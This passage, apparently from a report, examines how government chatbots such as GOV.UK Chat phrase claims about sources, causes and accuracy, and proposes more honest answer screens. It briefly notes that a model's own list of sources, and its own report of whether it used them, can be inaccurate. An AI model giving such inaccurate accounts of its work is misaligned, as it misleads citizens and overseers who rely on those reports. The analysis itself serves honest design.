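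Designers can also mislead people without meaning to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people watched three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One showed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how useful each possible action was. People with a background in AI thought the robot seemed smarter because of the numbers, even though they couldn't fully follow them. People without that background took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. The researchers had expected neither reaction. Ehsan and Riedl point out that such effects appear only once people use an explanation, so a service has to test its wording on readers.

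### Pages found and pages that support the answer

"We searched these pages" is the easiest of the common statements to prove, because the service only needs its search log. For GOV.UK Chat, "We found these pages" is more accurate, because it searches its whole index and the few pages shown under an answer are among those it found. "We searched GOV.UK" would overstate the search, since the index leaves out most of the site.

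Readers who see a list of sources may infer that the system studied those pages and that no other page matters. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues said a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research". The wording should at least match how the list was produced. In the XWiki bug report, the heading "Sources" was misleading because seven of the eight links were unrelated. "Pages we found" would have been true of all eight.

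"These pages support this answer" is true if the pages contain everything the answer says. To know this, the service would have to compare each sentence with the linked pages before showing the answer, and have people regularly audit the comparison, because automated checkers miss errors. GDS doesn't publish how often its linked pages support the chatbot's answers.

Even when a chatbot truthfully says that official pages support its answer, readers are likely to infer that the answer is complete and fits their case. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), gives a real example. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat that a person's pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so anyone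 with that pension and more than £2,000 of other taxable income might have to pay. The answer went on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance. But someone who stopped reading at "No" would have thought the matter was settled, and a line confirming that official pages supported the answer would have made this worse.

### Two meanings of "used"

"These pages were used to create this answer" can mean that the system gave the pages to the model, or that the pages caused the answer. A log can prove that the system gave the model the pages. To prove that the pages caused a particular answer, someone has to change the input and check whether the answer changes. Experiments with planted words show that a model's own list of sources is weak evidence of what caused its answer.

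A model's own list of sources doesn't establish which ones it used. A developer working on an AI search tool for Drupal, a web publishing system, proposed hiding the sources unless the model adds a marker to its reply saying it used them. Previously, the model had to add a marker when it hadn't used them, and people saw irrelevant links if it left the marker out. The proposed default is safer, but the software still relies on the model to report correctly whether it used the sources.

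British officials have made the claim in several ways. DSIT writes that users will see which pages "have informed" the answer. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament that answers are "exclusively drawn from" GOV.UK guidance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her wording is the strongest because it also rules out any influence from the model's training, which cannot be established from a log.

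The loose wording of "used to create this answer" matters to people who never open the link, because it encourages the belief that anything based on GOV.UK must be right. "Used" is arguably ordinary English here, since a student who lists the books used for an essay doesn't claim that each one changed a sentence, and a citizen with a deadline may not care what caused the answer. But the service could say, "We gave the AI sections of these pages and told it to answer only from GOV.UK guidance," and it can prove both parts from its records.

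### "This is why you got this answer"

To truthfully tell a citizen "this is why you got this answer", the service would have to know what caused that particular answer. Tests that remove source pages can show how the chatbot usually responds to a question, but not what produced one past answer. They also don't cover the instructions and filters that shape every answer, and readers will probably take "this is why" as a complete explanation.

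Most citizens who ask why they have 60 days want a justification, such as "The limit is 60 days because you aren't a carer". The service can give one honestly, but the heading should be "Why the limit is 60 days", not "Why you got this answer".

### "Our answers are 90% accurate"

GDS's 90% figure is the share of assessed answers that met its standard. To make a claim like this, a service needs a recent sample of questions similar to those people ask, and a published marking rule. GDS has published part of its rule, but hasn't said whether the 90% comes from the 1,338 questions whose answers it reviewed in the app study.

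A citizen may read 90% as the chance that the answer on the screen is right. But an average can hide a group for whom the chatbot is always wrong. Suppose 95 in every 100 people who ask about the invented grant aren't carers, and the chatbot tells everyone "60 days". Its accuracy on this question is

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

and every carer gets the wrong deadline. Accuracy can also vary by topic. LITRG's tests on tax suggested a rate below 90%, though its sample was small. In one case the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister, when tax may be due. Tax was among the most popular topics in the weeks after the chatbot's quiet release, according to the Government Digital Service.

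People also interpret percentages in different ways. Warren and colleagues showed interviewees a confidence percentage (not a test score) under an answer. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that stated accuracy affects people's trust, but that the effect depends on the accuracy they then observe. Someone who asks a government chatbot one question a year has almost no evidence that could correct their first impression.

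"In our latest tests, about 1 in 10 answers were wrong or incomplete" is more informative than "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", the phrase the Government Digital Service used in August 2026, and closer to what the service knows. Many people wouldn't consider a one-in-ten risk small if a grant depended on the answer.

Understating accuracy can also mislead people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that poor explanations can cause misplaced distrust and lead people to reject good output. A service whose answers are usually right shouldn't imply that most of them are guesses.

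### "Check before you act"

Telling citizens to check an answer implies that they are able to and that a check would reveal a mistake. The service could test whether this is true by giving people wrong answers with the usual links and counting how many notice the error. The test should include answers that leave something out. The Government Digital Service argues that because the links lead to the pages behind the answer, "it should be clear if there are any major differences". That is reasonable for a wrong number, but less so for a missing exception.

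The word "act" also leaves out people who decide to do nothing, such as the carer who gives up on day 70. "Check before you decide whether to apply" would include them.

Some questions need a person to answer them. CNA reported that Singapore's government says its chatbot doesn't replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public. A British citizen who can't tell from the page whether they count as a carer needs a phone number more than another link. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of answers and reminds them that the taxpayer is responsible for following the rules. A service that tells people to check its answers leaves much of that responsibility with them, so it should make checking as easy as it can.

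### Links, quotations or official text only

GDS currently treats links and a warning as enough. This keeps answers short and puts the official page one tap away. Without an official chatbot, many people would put the same questions to one that searches the open web. GDS cites Ofcom figures that 54% of British adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. But links protect only people who open them and find the relevant line, which experiments suggest is a minority, and the warning looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

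A stricter policy would require a checked quotation from the source page for every claim. Software can confirm that the words are on the page, and the citizen can compare them with the answer without leaving the screen. But a quotation can still mislead if it leaves out an exception that follows it. An answer with four claims would also need four quotations, and people don't read long answers on a phone. The Open Data Institute warns that wordy chatbots can overwhelm people with unrelated information. It also found that forcing models to be concise made them less accurate, though it tested them without GOV.UK pages, so a chatbot that has the pages might do better.

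The strictest policy is to show only text that officials wrote. The AI would interpret the question and choose a passage but write nothing itself. An official would then be accountable for every sentence, and "This text is from the grant page" would be true. GDS's web trial gives this policy some support, because users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing alone but only comparable to the site's ordinary search, according to DSIT. But the same users found it a better starting point because it could combine several pages, which it couldn't do under this policy. Official wording doesn't prevent omissions either. The American tax assistant that wrongly ruled out a deduction for household help was using replies that officials had written.

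The right policy depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Links and a warning are enough for an office's opening hours. For a deadline, an amount of money or an eligibility condition, the service should also quote the rule. One or two quotations for the most important claims would answer much of the objection about length. Showing only the official text makes most sense where a paraphrase could easily change the meaning, as in some immigration rules.

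### Two versions of one answer

Suppose a citizen asks how long they have to apply for the invented grant, without mentioning whether they are a carer. A screen that overclaims might read:

> You have 60 days to apply. We used the official grant page to create this answer. Our answers are 90% accurate, so we recommend checking before you act.

A more honest screen would be:

> You have 60 days to apply, or 90 days if you're a carer. On 5 May, the grant page read: "Apply within 60 days; carers have 90 days." If you're not sure whether you count as a carer, you can call the grant team before you decide whether to apply. An AI model wrote this answer. About 1 in 10 answers in our latest tests were wrong or incomplete.

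| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The first line includes carers | A flat "60 days" implies that there are no exceptions |
| A quotation replaces "Why you got this answer" and "used" | Software can check the quotation, but nobody has tested what caused the answer |
| The quotation has a date | The citizen may reopen the conversation after the rule has changed |
| The prompt to check names carers and a phone line | The citizen knows what to look for, and the page may not define a carer |
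| "Decide whether to apply" replaces "act" | It includes people who are about to give up |
| "An AI model wrote this answer" is new | Readers might otherwise assume that an official wrote it |
| "About 1 in 10 answers in our latest tests" replaces "90% accurate" | It describes past tests, not the chance that this answer is right |

The software should copy the whole line from the page, so that the 90 days appear even if the model leaves them out of its own sentence. GDS would also have to confirm that "wrong or incomplete" covers every way an answer can fail its standard. Details of how the system works can go behind a link labelled "How we made this answer". The text there could explain that the service gave the model sections of the grant page, and that what the model learned in training may also have influenced the answer.

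The second screen is longer than the first, at 65 words to 29, so the objection about length applies here too. GDS could test it by showing each version to different people, then asking them how long a carer has and whether the answer could be wrong even if the page is right. The second version gives carers the right deadline in its first line, so they get it even if they read no further. One line is enough because this rule has only one exception. For a rule with a dozen exceptions, the first line should be "It depends on your circumstances", followed by a question about the circumstance most likely to change the answer.
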